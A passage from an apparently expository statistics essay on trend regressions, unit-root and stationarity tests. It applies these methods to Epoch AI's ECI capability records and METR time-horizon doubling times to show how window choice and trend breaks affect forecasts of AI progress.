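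### Why longer series and robust errors do not fix it

A longer sample makes the problem worse. According to Ventosa-Santaulària, Peter Phillips proved in 1986 that the t-ratio from regressing one random walk on an unrelated one grows with the square root of the sample size. The probability of a false positive therefore approaches one as the sample grows, and R² does not fall towards zero.

Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, extended the theory to regressions on time. They showed that standard F tests, including the usual test of a slope, are poor at telling a trend from a random walk. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares each residual with the one before it, was much more informative. It is close to 2 when the errors are independent and falls towards zero when one long random walk is regressed on another.

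Most statistical software offers "robust" standard errors that allow for some correlation between neighbouring errors, but these help only a little with random walks. In simulations by Ventosa-Santaulària with unrelated random walks, they reduced the rate of false findings from 68% to 57% with 50 observations, and from 90% to 77% with 500. Phillips notes that a time trend fitted to a random walk also remains significant in large samples with these corrections. They fall short because they account only for correlation between errors a limited distance apart, while in a random walk the correlation extends across the whole sample.

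McCallum (2010) argued in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that economists had overstated the problem. Regressions of one random walk on another usually leave obvious autocorrelation in the residuals, and a careful researcher would notice it and refit the equation with a correction. In McCallum's simulations, the corrected tests found false relationships at close to the intended rate.

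That is a fair defence of careful researchers, but it applies less well to time trends. A common correction, the Cochrane–Orcutt method, estimates the share $\rho$ of each error that carries over to the next observation. It then replaces every value with that value minus $\rho$ times the previous one. If the explanatory variable is a random walk, the transformed variable still moves around a lot. If it is the date, $t$ becomes

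$$t - \rho(t-1) = \rho + (1-\rho)t$$

which hardly changes when $\rho$ is close to 1. The regression then struggles to separate the slope from the intercept. Nelson and Kang found that the correction only partly removed the bias towards finding a trend. Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, advised against the method altogether for trends with highly persistent errors. In their large-sample calculations for a unit root, its slope was off by more than two of the best achievable standard errors about 20% of the time. Two alternatives that make use of the first observation missed by that much only about 5% of the time.

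The standard error can also be badly wrong without an exact unit root. Canjels and Watson's formulas imply that, in a long series with first-order autoregressive errors, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

If half of each miss carries over to the next observation, the factor is 1.7. If 90% carries over, it is 4.4.

### When the walk has drift

AI capability has risen, so the more relevant case is a random walk with drift $\mu$. Because the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, the fitted slope is $\mu$ plus a weighted average of the shocks, and it equals $\mu$ on average. The fitted line removes the drift completely, so the residuals are the same as without drift. The two variance formulas and the gap between them are therefore unchanged.

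For large $n$, the slope's true variance is close to $1.2\,\sigma^2/n$, so the slope converges on the drift as the series gets longer. In this sense, a line fitted to a drifting random walk is not spurious. The simple average of the changes has a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$, which is why Canjels and Watson, citing Durlauf and Phillips, give the least-squares slope an efficiency of 5/6 when there is a unit root.

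Estimating the slope precisely takes more data if the series is a random walk. The slope's standard error is inversely proportional to the length of the series raised to the power 1.5 when errors are independent around a fixed line, but only to the square root of the length for a random walk. If records kept arriving at the same pace, halving the uncertainty in the slope fitted to 21 months of ECI data would take a series of about 33 months with independent errors and seven years with a random walk.

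Canjels and Watson point out that when the errors have a unit root, no method can estimate the intercept accurately, even with unlimited data. If a capability series is a random walk, "above trend" therefore means only above the line that happened to fit this sample.

Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, fitted one straight line to the logarithm of US output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, and extended both to 1987. Output per person did trend upward, growing by an average of 1.7% a year from 1951 to 1986, but the two forecasts were far from each other and from the actual figure. Each decade's slope reflected that decade's shocks as well as the long-run growth rate. The forecasts' error bands, calculated as if output were stationary around a line, were also unreliable.

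Phillips has defended trend regressions. As Ventosa-Santaulària explains, he regards lines and other smooth curves as a coordinate system for describing a path, so a significant slope in a driftless random walk is not a mistake, because the path did go up or down over that period. This is right about the past, and a line through the ECI records is a good summary of how fast the frontier rose between September 2024 and June 2026. But forecasters want the drift, because only that part of the slope should continue, and the textbook standard error greatly understates how far the fitted slope may be from the drift.

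### The line through the ECI records

Fitting the 13 record ECI scores against their release dates gives

$$\text{ECI} = 137.30 + 14.18 \times (\text{years since 12 September 2024})$$

which matches the line that Epoch AI publishes. The squared distances of the scores from their mean add up to 696.3. The line accounts for 681.6 of this and leaves 14.7, so R² is 0.979. Dividing 14.7 by the 11 degrees of freedom and taking the square root gives a typical miss of 1.16 points.

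The slope is 22.6 times its textbook standard error of 0.63 points a year, and its usual 95% range is 12.8 to 15.6 points a year. If this range were right, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would equal 15 to 19 months of progress at the current rate.

Now suppose the series is a random walk with drift, and the variance of the shocks is proportional to the time between records. Repeating the derivation with the actual, uneven dates gives a correction factor of 3.9, slightly below the 4.1 for 13 evenly spaced observations. The standard error becomes about 2.5 points a year, and two standard errors either side of the slope gives a range of roughly 9 to 19 points a year. The same 20-point gap would then represent 13 to 26 months.

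Even this interval may be too narrow, because the size of the shocks was estimated from the scatter around the line. Taking the changes between records at face value would give larger shocks and a standard error of about 3.7. Either way, a slope of 14.2 is several standard errors from zero, so there is still strong evidence of a trend after the correction. But the forecaster can be less confident that the rate is close to 14 rather than, say, 10 or 18.

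Epoch's 500 resampled versions of the index all cover the same AI models with the same release dates, so they still leave out the uncertainty about how the slope would have changed if a research breakthrough had come a year later or not at all.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of METR time horizons, using ten GPT models released between February 2019 and November 2025, and extends the line to the end of 2030. If ten evenly spaced observations came from a random walk, the textbook standard error of their slope would be too small by a factor of 3.6. The factor for this fit would be somewhat different, because the release dates are uneven and not all ten models set records.

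### Why a high R² does not help

An R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems that scores stay close to a fixed line. R² compares the misses with the total variation in the scores, and nearly all of that variation comes from the 25.8-point rise. If every miss in the ECI fit were twice as large, R² would still be 0.92.

With 13 evenly spaced observations, the two models also happen to predict exactly the same amount of scatter. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected residual sum of squares is $(n-2)\sigma^2$, or $11\sigma^2$. For a random walk whose shocks have variance $\sigma^2$, it is $\sigma^2(n^2-4)/15$, which is also $11\sigma^2$ when $n=13$. Take a standard deviation of 1.16 points in both cases, and a rise of 2.05 points per step, which is 14.18 points a year at the records' average spacing of 53 days. These are the results to expect:

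| | Independent errors around a line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Residual sum of squares | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| R² (from expected sums of squares) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| True standard error of the slope, points a year | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Spread added by shocks over the next ten steps, points | none that lasts | 3.7 |

A forecaster who saw only the R² would have no reason to prefer one column to the other.

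As the series gets longer, R² approaches 1 under both models. For a random walk with drift, the unexplained share is roughly $0.8\,\sigma^2/(n\mu^2)$. R² can get close to 1 even when the explanatory variable is irrelevant, if both series drift. Granger and Newbold cite an extreme case from economics, a regression of British consumption on the money stock and a measure of spending for 1947 to 1962. Its adjusted R² was 0.99, but fell to −0.03 when the same regression was run on yearly changes.

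R² also does not depend on the order of the misses, which is all that distinguishes a fading error from a permanent one. The misses affect R² only through the sum of their squares, which is the same whether positive and negative misses alternate or come in long runs.

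## Checking the residuals and testing for a unit root

To check for persistence in the residuals, a forecaster can plot them by date, measure how strongly each one correlates with the one before it, and run two tests, one that assumes a unit root and one that assumes there isn't one. Epoch AI publishes an adjusted R² for its line through the ECI records, but no autocorrelation or unit-root test. A forecaster can calculate both from Epoch's table of scores.

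### Plotting the misses

These are the distances of the 13 records from the fitted line, in ECI points. The running total is used in a later test.

| Model | Residual | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| o1 | +1.65 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.43 | 0.55 |
| o3 | +1.38 | 1.93 |
| o3-pro | −0.31 | 1.62 |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.55 |
| GPT-5 Pro | −2.15 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.01 | −1.61 |
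| GPT-5.2 Pro | +0.11 | −1.51 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | −0.92 | −2.43 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | +0.32 | −2.11 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | +1.58 | −0.53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.53 | 0.00 |

If the errors were persistent, the residuals would form a few long runs above or below the trend line. They form eight runs, close to the average of 7.5 for a random ordering of six positive and seven negative values. The residuals do dip slightly in the middle of the series, where five of the six records from June 2025 to February 2026 are below the line, and the last three records in the series are above it.

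The residuals from Epoch's other line, fitted to ten records set by non-reasoning models, look very different. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above the line, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, is 2.7 below it. The residuals then rise almost steadily, and GPT-4.5 is 2.1 points above the line. A straight line clearly leaves something out, either a bend in the trend or a drifting level.

### Lag-1 autocorrelation and Durbin–Watson

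The lag-1 autocorrelation, $r$, measures how much each residual resembles the one before it. It is the sum of the products of consecutive residuals, divided by the sum of squared residuals. For the 13 ECI records, $r$ is $0.38/14.7$, or 0.03. For the ten non-reasoning records it is only 0.19, despite the obvious pattern, because the big drop from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus cancels much of the similarity among the rest. Since $r$ can be low even when there is a clear pattern, it is a good idea to look at the plot first.

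The Durbin–Watson statistic uses the differences between neighbouring residuals:

$$DW = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n}(e_t-e_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2} \approx 2(1-r)$$

The test's null hypothesis, the assumption we reject only if the data fit it badly, is that the errors have no autocorrelation. Low values of the statistic are evidence of persistence. For the ECI residuals, the statistic is $27.9/14.7$, or 1.90.

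The usual benchmark of 2 is slightly too low for a series this short. With 13 evenly spaced observations and normally distributed errors, the average is 2.18 for independent errors around a line and about 1.2 for a random walk. The 5% critical value is about 1.34, so the ECI line passes easily, but roughly a third of random walks of this length would also pass. A value of 1.90 or more would occur about 70% of the time with independent errors and about 10% of the time with a random walk. This favours independent errors, but not by enough to rule out a random walk.

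Residuals from a fitted line understate persistence because the line is fitted to the same data. With 13 points, their average autocorrelation is only 0.2 to 0.3, whether the series is a random walk or has a true carry-over of 0.7.

### Errors that fade slowly

In a long series with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, an error has a correlation of $\rho$ with each of its two neighbours, $\rho^2$ with the next two, and so on. Adding these up gives

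$$1 + 2\rho + 2\rho^2 + \dots = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

which is how much larger the variance of a sum of errors is than it would be if they were independent. Its square root is the factor in Canjels and Watson's formulas by which the usual standard error is too small. At $\rho = 0.7$ the ratio is 5.7 and its square root is 2.4, so 100 scores carry about as much information on the trend as 18 independent ones.

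With 13 evenly spaced scores and $\rho = 0.7$, the exact factor by which ordinary least squares understates the slope's standard error is 2.2. This is partly because the slope varies 1.6 times as much as it would with independent errors. The residuals are also about a quarter smaller than the true errors, because the fitted line follows some of them.

The Newey–West method estimates the extra variance in the slope from the data, without changing the fitted line. For each score, we multiply the residual by the difference between the release date and the average date, then estimate how these products covary with earlier ones. We add these covariances to the slope's variance, with weights that fall to zero after a chosen number of lags.

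With two lags, the Newey–West standard error of the ECI slope is 0.52 points a year, or 0.56 with the usual small-sample adjustment. The textbook figure is 0.63, so the correction meant to widen the range makes it narrower. Some of this comes from the way least squares works. Residuals always add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big(\sum e_t\Big)^2 = \sum e_t^2 + 2\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_t e_t e_{t-k}$$

The covariances at all lags must therefore have a negative sum, however persistent the true errors are. The same holds for the products that Newey–West uses. In a long series this negative total is spread over many lags and hardly matters, but with 13 scores it can outweigh the persistence that the method is meant to detect.

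Prais–Winsten estimation refits the line like the Cochrane–Orcutt method but keeps the first observation, multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (Diebold and Kilian, 1999) cites Canjels and Watson's finding that Prais–Winsten gives the best trend estimates when $\rho$ is close to 1.

The method corrects the standard error using an estimate of $\rho$, which could be far too low in a short series. An estimate of 0.3 implies multiplying the standard error by about 1.4. With 13 scores, however, an estimate of 0.3 would be unremarkable even if the true $\rho$ were 0.7, which requires a factor of 2.2, or 1, which requires a factor of 4.1. For the ECI, the estimate is 0.03 and the correction is about 3%. This small correction does not confirm that the textbook standard error is right, because the estimate of $\rho$ could be too low.

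### The Dickey–Fuller test

The Dickey–Fuller test takes a unit root as its null hypothesis. Start with a first-order autoregression around the line $a + bt$. Writing out the equation for $y_t$ and subtracting $y_{t-1}$ from both sides gives

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha_1 + \alpha_0 t + \gamma y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \gamma = \rho - 1$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is the change from the previous observation. If errors fade, a score above the trend tends to precede a smaller gain, so $\gamma$ is negative. With a unit root, $\gamma$ is zero and the current level is no help in predicting the next change. The test statistic is the estimate of $\gamma$ divided by its standard error.

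The augmented version of the test adds past changes, $\Delta y_{t-1}$, $\Delta y_{t-2}$ and so on, to the right-hand side. MacKinnon (1990), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, advises adding enough of them to make the remaining errors look like white noise, meaning they have no autocorrelation. Each added lag removes one observation from the sample and adds one parameter to estimate. The ECI residuals show so little autocorrelation that the version with no added lags is reasonable.

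Ordinary t-tables do not apply under a unit root, because least squares tends to underestimate $\rho$ and the statistic is usually well below zero. With a trend term in the regression, these are the critical values, and a statistic below them rejects a unit root:

| Observations in the regression | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −4.38 | −3.60 |
| 50 | −4.15 | −3.50 |
| 100 | −4.04 | −3.45 |
| Very many | −3.96 | −3.41 |

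Thirteen records give only 12 changes. MacKinnon found that critical values closely follow a constant plus terms in $1/T$ and $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of observations in the regression. Extending the table with this formula gives a 5% critical value of about −3.9 for $T=12$. This is an extrapolation, since the smallest samples in MacKinnon's simulations had 18 observations.

The regression on the ECI residuals, with a constant and the release date included, gives an estimated $\rho$ of 0.03 and a statistic of −2.96, well short of −3.9, so the test does not reject a unit root. A common shortcut omits the constant and the date on the grounds that the first fit has already removed the trend. It gives −3.25, but only because it does not count the trend line's parameters. MacKinnon shows that two-step statistics are larger in magnitude by a factor of about $\sqrt{(T-1)/(T-3)}$, here 1.11,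 so they should not be compared with one-step critical values.

The treatment of dates matters far more. Standard software assumes evenly spaced observations, and running the same regression on the 13 raw scores in order gives a test statistic of −5.8, which rejects a unit root even at the 1% level. Most of the difference comes from o1-mini. The next record, o1, arrived 96 days later, but a trend fitted by record number treats that gap as one ordinary step. o1-mini then falls three points below the fitted line and o1 about one point above it, which looks like a large deviation that disappeared in a single step.

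### Why 13 records cannot reject a unit root

It may seem odd that errors with an estimated carry-over of 0.03 are compatible with a carry-over of 1. The arithmetic of the test explains it. If the estimate is $r$, its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{(1-r^2)/(T-3)}$, and the statistic is therefore close to

$$-\sqrt{(T-3)\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}}$$

For $T=12$ and $r=0$ this is exactly −3. To reach −3.9, $r$ would have to be about −0.25, so a record above the line would typically be followed by one below it. Even if the true errors were independent, the test's power, meaning its probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, would be less than one half with 13 records.

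If the estimated carry-over from one record to the next were zero, the test would need about 18 records to reject a unit root, which would take about nine more months at the average pace of one record every 53 days. If the estimate were 0.7, it would need about 70 records, or ten years of data. At 0.9, it would need more than 30 years of data.

So we learn little about the ECI from failing to reject a unit root. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt made this point about economics in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*. Researchers had concluded that most aggregate series contain a unit root, but the tests reject a unit root only when there is strong evidence against it, so the usual failure to reject might only mean that the data are not very informative.

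### The KPSS test

Their remedy, known as the KPSS test after its four eventual authors, swaps the two hypotheses. Kagalwala (2022), in *kpsstest*, describes it as splitting a series into a trend, a random walk and a stationary error:

$$y_t = \alpha + \xi t + w_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} + v_t$$

The null hypothesis is that the shocks $v_t$ have zero variance, so the random walk never moves and the series is trend-stationary. To run the test, fit a line and keep a running total $S_t$ of its residuals. Persistent errors push this total far from zero before it returns. The statistic is

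$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{\sum_t S_t^2}{n^2 s^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $s^2$ estimates the variance of the errors, allowing for some autocorrelation with the same declining weights as Newey–West. With a trend, values above 0.119, 0.146 and 0.216 reject trend-stationarity at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels. Kagalwala's values for 50 observations are almost the same.

For the ECI, the squared running totals add up to 26.3. With no allowance for autocorrelation, the statistic is 0.138, which rejects trend-stationarity at 10% but not at 5%. The original KPSS paper used two rules for choosing the number of lags. For 13 observations, the short rule gives two lags and a statistic of 0.119, right at the 10% threshold. The long rule gives seven lags and a statistic of 0.27, which rejects at 1%.

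The result with seven lags should carry little weight. The residuals' covariances must be negative on balance, so including this many of them shrinks $s^2$ to about half the residuals' ordinary variance, which doubles the statistic. Even with no lags, the value is fairly high for errors that seem independent, because the residuals sag faintly. The sag moves their running total from 1.9 down to −2.4 and back but barely affects the similarity between neighbouring records. A slight acceleration in the trend or a break in its slope could produce the same sag.

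Kagalwala warns that the KPSS test also rejects too often when errors are stationary but highly persistent. He recommends a version with different weights and an automatic choice of lags, which does better in small samples. With 13 observations, though, any estimate of $s^2$ will be rough.

### Reading the two tests together

The two tests have opposite null hypotheses, so there are four possible pairs of results:

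| Dickey–Fuller | KPSS | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a unit root | Does not reject trend-stationarity | Errors fade |
| Does not reject | Rejects | Errors are permanent |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | The data cannot settle it |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither simple model fits, or a setting is wrong |

At the 5% level, the ECI records fall in the third row if the forecaster uses actual dates and two lags. Using seven lags in the KPSS test moves them to the second row. Ignoring the dates in both tests moves them to the first, because the Dickey–Fuller statistic becomes −5.8 and the KPSS statistic, with two lags, drops to 0.10. Someone who reported only one of these pairs of results could present an effect of the chosen settings as a finding about AI progress. The third row is the most defensible because it uses the actual dates and does not require estimating seven covariances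 from 13 numbers.

### Unit roots that no test can find

More data would help distinguish a pure random walk from independent errors. But most series are probably neither, and Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, argued that no finite sample can settle whether a series has a unit root in general. Any series with a unit root can be written as a random walk plus a stationary part, and the random walk can be arbitrarily small. So for any trend-stationary series, there is a unit-root series so similar that one could hardly tell them apart from a given sample. The reverse is also true, since a series with $\rho = 0.999$ behaves much like a random walk for hundreds of steps.

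Blough (1992), in *The Relationship between Power and Level for Generic Unit Root Tests*, used this to show that if a test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every possible unit-root series, including those that closely resemble stationary ones, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for any stationary series. Such a test is useless for telling the two kinds of series apart.

Practical tests avoid this limit by making assumptions about the series. The Dickey–Fuller test, for example, assumes that a small number of past changes captures all the short-run behaviour. Every test needs such assumptions, and Cochrane objects only to forgetting them. If they are wrong, the result can be misleading in the other direction. For example, when measurement error hides a random walk, a Dickey–Fuller test with too few lags will reject a unit root too often.

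This case is quite plausible for the ECI. The published 90% intervals for the records correspond to standard deviations of about 0.9 to 1.9 points, and the typical miss from the line is 1.16. Measurement error could therefore account for all of the scatter, although some of that error is shared between models and would not show up in the scatter. If the series also contained a random walk whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.5 points per record, the walk would contribute on average less than a fifth of the squared residuals, and the rest would look independent. Thirteen records are too few to rule out such a walk, yet after three years, or about 21 records, its accumulated shocks would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, twice the typical miss today.

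Cochrane also questioned whether it matters exactly which kind of series one has, since knowing whether it has a unit root does not settle which approximation to use. If the random-walk part is tiny compared with the scatter, formulas for a trend-stationary series may describe a short sample better than the technically correct unit-root formulas. If $\rho$ is just below 1, unit-root formulas may do better even though the series is trend-stationary. Cochrane later wrote that there is "no substitute for plotting the data and thinking about what makes sense."

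Lawrence Christiano and Martin Eichenbaum raised both doubts about US output in their 1990 paper "Unit Roots in Real GNP: Do We Know, and Do We Care?" A popular answer became that we don't know and don't care.

### Testing in order to forecast

Forecasters have to care whether a series has a unit root, because models with and without one lead to different predictions. Diebold and Senhadji (1996), in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again*, wrote that uncritically repeating that we don't know and don't care is as irresponsible as assuming that every series is of one type. They argued that tests can be informative over long spans, even for US output. Their data on output per person covered 125 years, while the worked ECI series covers less than two.

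Diebold and Kilian argued that a unit-root test should be judged by whether it helps a forecaster choose a model that predicts well, even if that model is not the true one. They simulated trending series with $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1, sample sizes from 25 to 1,000, and forecasts up to 100 steps ahead, running 20,000 trials for each. They compared three strategies: always fitting a trend with fading errors, always assuming a random walk with drift, and using a 5% Dickey–Fuller test to choose between the two.

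Neither always assuming a random walk nor always fitting a trend gave the best forecasts in every case. In small samples the random walk often forecast better even when it was false, provided that $\rho$ was high. The trend model requires an estimate of $\rho$, which in a short series is usually too low and occasionally above 1, and an estimate above 1 makes long-range forecasts absurd. In large samples the trend model did better when the random walk was false. If errors fade, a long-range forecast from the last observation includes that observation's error as well as the future one, so its average squared error is about twice that of a well-estimated trend. At $\rho = 0.5$, the trend model was better at every sample size and forecast length.

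Choosing the model with a unit-root test predicted at least as well as always assuming a random walk in almost every case, and often better than always fitting a trend. The test's low power even helped in some cases. When $\rho$ was close to 1 and the sample was short, the test usually failed to reject the random walk, which predicted better than the fitted trend even though it was the wrong model.

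This is a convincing defence of testing, but it is hard to apply to 13 records. The strategy works because the test switches to a trend model when errors clearly fade. With 12 changes, the test would usually fail to switch even if the errors were independent, a case in which a random-walk forecast does comparatively badly. Following the rule on the ECI today would mean choosing the random walk, mostly because it is the test's default. Diebold and Kilian note that there is nothing special about the 5% level and suggest tuning it for forecast accuracy. A 10% level would not change the outcome here, since the critical value for 12 changes would still be about −3.4.

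## Choosing the start date, the end date and the breaks

A random-walk forecast of the ECI starts from the latest record and adds the drift for each year ahead. The usual estimate of the drift uses only the first and last scores. A fitted line uses all of them, but its slope still depends on the start and end dates the forecaster chooses, and on whether they fit one line or two.

### How each estimate uses the dates

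For records $y_1, \dots, y_n$ released at times $T_1, \dots, T_n$, the drift estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_n - y_1}{T_n - T_1}$$

The average change per step depends only on the first and last scores, because every score in between cancels out. With 13 evenly spaced records, each of the 12 changes gets a weight of 0.083. Least squares gives more weight to changes in the middle of the series, from 0.033 for the first and last changes to 0.115 for the two central ones.

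With the actual ECI dates, a one-point gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro adds 0.84 points a year to the fitted slope, while the same gain between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 adds 0.22. Either gain adds 0.58 points a year to the drift estimate.

The drift is calculated from only two scores, so it is sensitive to errors in either. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini, the first record, runs from 133.0 to 138.0. Raising that score from the bottom of its interval to the top lowers the drift from 17.0 points a year to 14.1, but lowers the least-squares slope only from 15.2 to 13.8.

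If the errors around the line are independent, with the typical size of 1.16 points, the estimated drift has a standard error of 0.94 points a year, compared with 0.63 for the fitted slope. If the series is a random walk, the drift has the slightly smaller standard error, about 2.3 compared with 2.5. The drift estimate ignores the scores between the first and last, but in a pure random walk those scores contain no further information about the drift.

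### Four windows on the ECI

| Window | Drift, points a year | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to June 2026 (all 13 records) | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| September 2024 to October 2025 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 21.1 | 19.8 |
| September 2024 to November 2026 | 17.3 | – |

At 12.8 points a year, a gain of 20 points takes 19 months. At 21.1 it takes 11.

The drift between any two records equals the slope of the full line plus the change in residual per year between them. GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, was 2.15 points below the line, the lowest residual of any record. GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026, was 1.58 points above it, close to the highest. The residual therefore rose 3.73 points in 0.54 years, or 6.9 points a year, which raises the drift from the line's slope of 14.2 to 21.1. Choosing this window because progress looks fast in it raises the estimate by selecting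 a start well below the line and an end well above it.

The short window also gives an imprecise estimate. If the series is a random walk with shocks of the size estimated from the residuals, a drift measured over half a year has a standard error of about 4 points a year. A gap of 6.9 is then less than two standard errors, which is unsurprising for a window chosen after looking at the chart.

The fourth window adds the record of 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 set on 9 November. That single score raises the drift from 14.9 to 17.3, because it becomes the end point and implies a pace of 27.5 points a year since June. Part of that may come from joining two versions of the index. The least-squares entry is blank because that estimate also needs any records set between June and November.

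Ending on the day of a record also raises the drift. If the forecaster instead stops on 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5's 162.5 was still the best score, the drift falls to 13.1. But this understates the drift, because the period starts on the day of a new record and ends after a wait without one. It is better to measure from record to record.

### METR's doubling times

METR's results depend on the window even more than Epoch's. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times, in days, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them:

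| Models included | Old tasks (Time Horizon 1.0) | New tasks (Time Horizon 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| 2023 onward | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| 2024 onward | 108.9 | 88.6 |

With the new tasks, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 raises the implied growth from 3.6-fold to 17-fold a year. Switching from the old tasks to the new ones matters less. It shortens the doubling times for the two later start dates by about a fifth and leaves the one for 2019 almost the same.

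METR's intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from the choice of start and end dates. ErnestScribbler's check of human completion times does not address the dates either. It also did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the estimated doubling time wrong.

Adding new models also changes the results. According to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's estimate of the doubling time from 2023 onward fell to 122.6 days (99.6 to 149.1) in February 2026, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. The newsletter's own fit to the latest six months gave 45.5 days, which would mean 260-fold growth in a year. A fit to so few months mostly reflects the gap between a few models.

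A long window can be just as misleading. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with an 80th percentile of around 40.

Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. If we extrapolate from METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 at the time, the old-task doubling times for the three windows give horizons of about 20, 26 and 62 hours at the end of 2026. The choice of start date alone could put a forecast well above Cotra's 80th percentile.

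### The accelerations that Epoch and METR found

A forecaster who thinks the pace has changed can fit two lines. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to 2021 and fitted two connected straight segments to the 17 models that had held the record. It tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point, within the middle 80% of the release dates, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

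The best date was 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, or 1.85 times as fast. Epoch then resampled the data and refitted the lines to get 90% intervals:

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before | 8.3 | 6–11 |
| Slope after | 15.5 | 13–18 |
| Ratio of slopes | 1.85 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 – 19 August 2024 |

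A similar fit to METR's time horizons put a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

In its later analysis, the source of the 13-record series, Epoch AI instead split the data by type of model. It found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, and 6 points a year for the others. The two lines do not have to meet, and on 12 September 2024 the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other.

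That jump may explain why the searched date and its whole interval fall before the first reasoning models came out. Segments that have to meet cannot represent a jump, so the fit has to bend earlier to reach the higher level in time. Epoch's two separate lines, if extended, cross in early February 2024, so a jump in September with a steeper slope after it can look like a bend several months earlier.

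A more recent break is in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined data OpenAI published on 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity on unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, and a lower value means better prediction. Their two-segment fit, which leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, breaks in February 2026. Before then, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 per year, and afterwards it fell by 0.156 per year, 7.1 times as fast.

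The fast segment covers at most nine months of releases, and a jump could again account for part of its rise. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a backlog of research then took effect all at once. If so, much of the steep slope would be catching up and should not continue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but mentioned a concern that the data might not account for a change in how OpenAI's models tokenize text. Over the same period, the ECI rose by more than 25 points. A break in pretraining loss is therefore a poor reason to put one in an ECI forecast. METR has looked into why the ECI and its own index, the MCI, show no matching break. Its tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring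 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

### How a break can look like a unit root

Suppose a series has 17 evenly spaced scores, no random errors, and a slope that gets steeper at the middle score. A single straight line fitted to it is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. The residuals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.78 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.16, however slight the bend. Both numbers suggest very persistent errors, although the series has none.

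Pierre Perron showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) that ignoring a break in the trend could mislead unit-root tests. Economists had found unit roots in most long series for the US economy. Perron allowed each trend one break, at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, and then rejected a unit root in 11 of 14 series. On this reading, most shocks to the economy faded, and only one or two rare events had lasting effects.

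The same could be true of AI. A single trend line fitted from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 would leave persistent residuals even if the arrival of reasoning models were the only event with a lasting effect. Starting the worked series in September 2024 is one way to allow for that break.

Perron treated the break dates as known. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that Perron had picked them after seeing the data. When they estimated the break date from the data and adjusted the critical values, the evidence against a unit root weakened for many of the same series.

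### How a random walk can look like a break

A random walk with constant drift has fast and slow stretches by chance. A search for the best break will usually find a date that separates them, and the difference will often be significant in standard tests.

Epoch compared its two-segment fit with a single line using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln(\text{RSS}/n) + k\ln n$$

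where RSS is the sum of squared misses and $k$ is the number of parameters. Lower is better. The single line has two parameters and a BIC of 50.4. The two segments have four, counting the break date, and a BIC of 47.0. Epoch converts the difference into odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the break.

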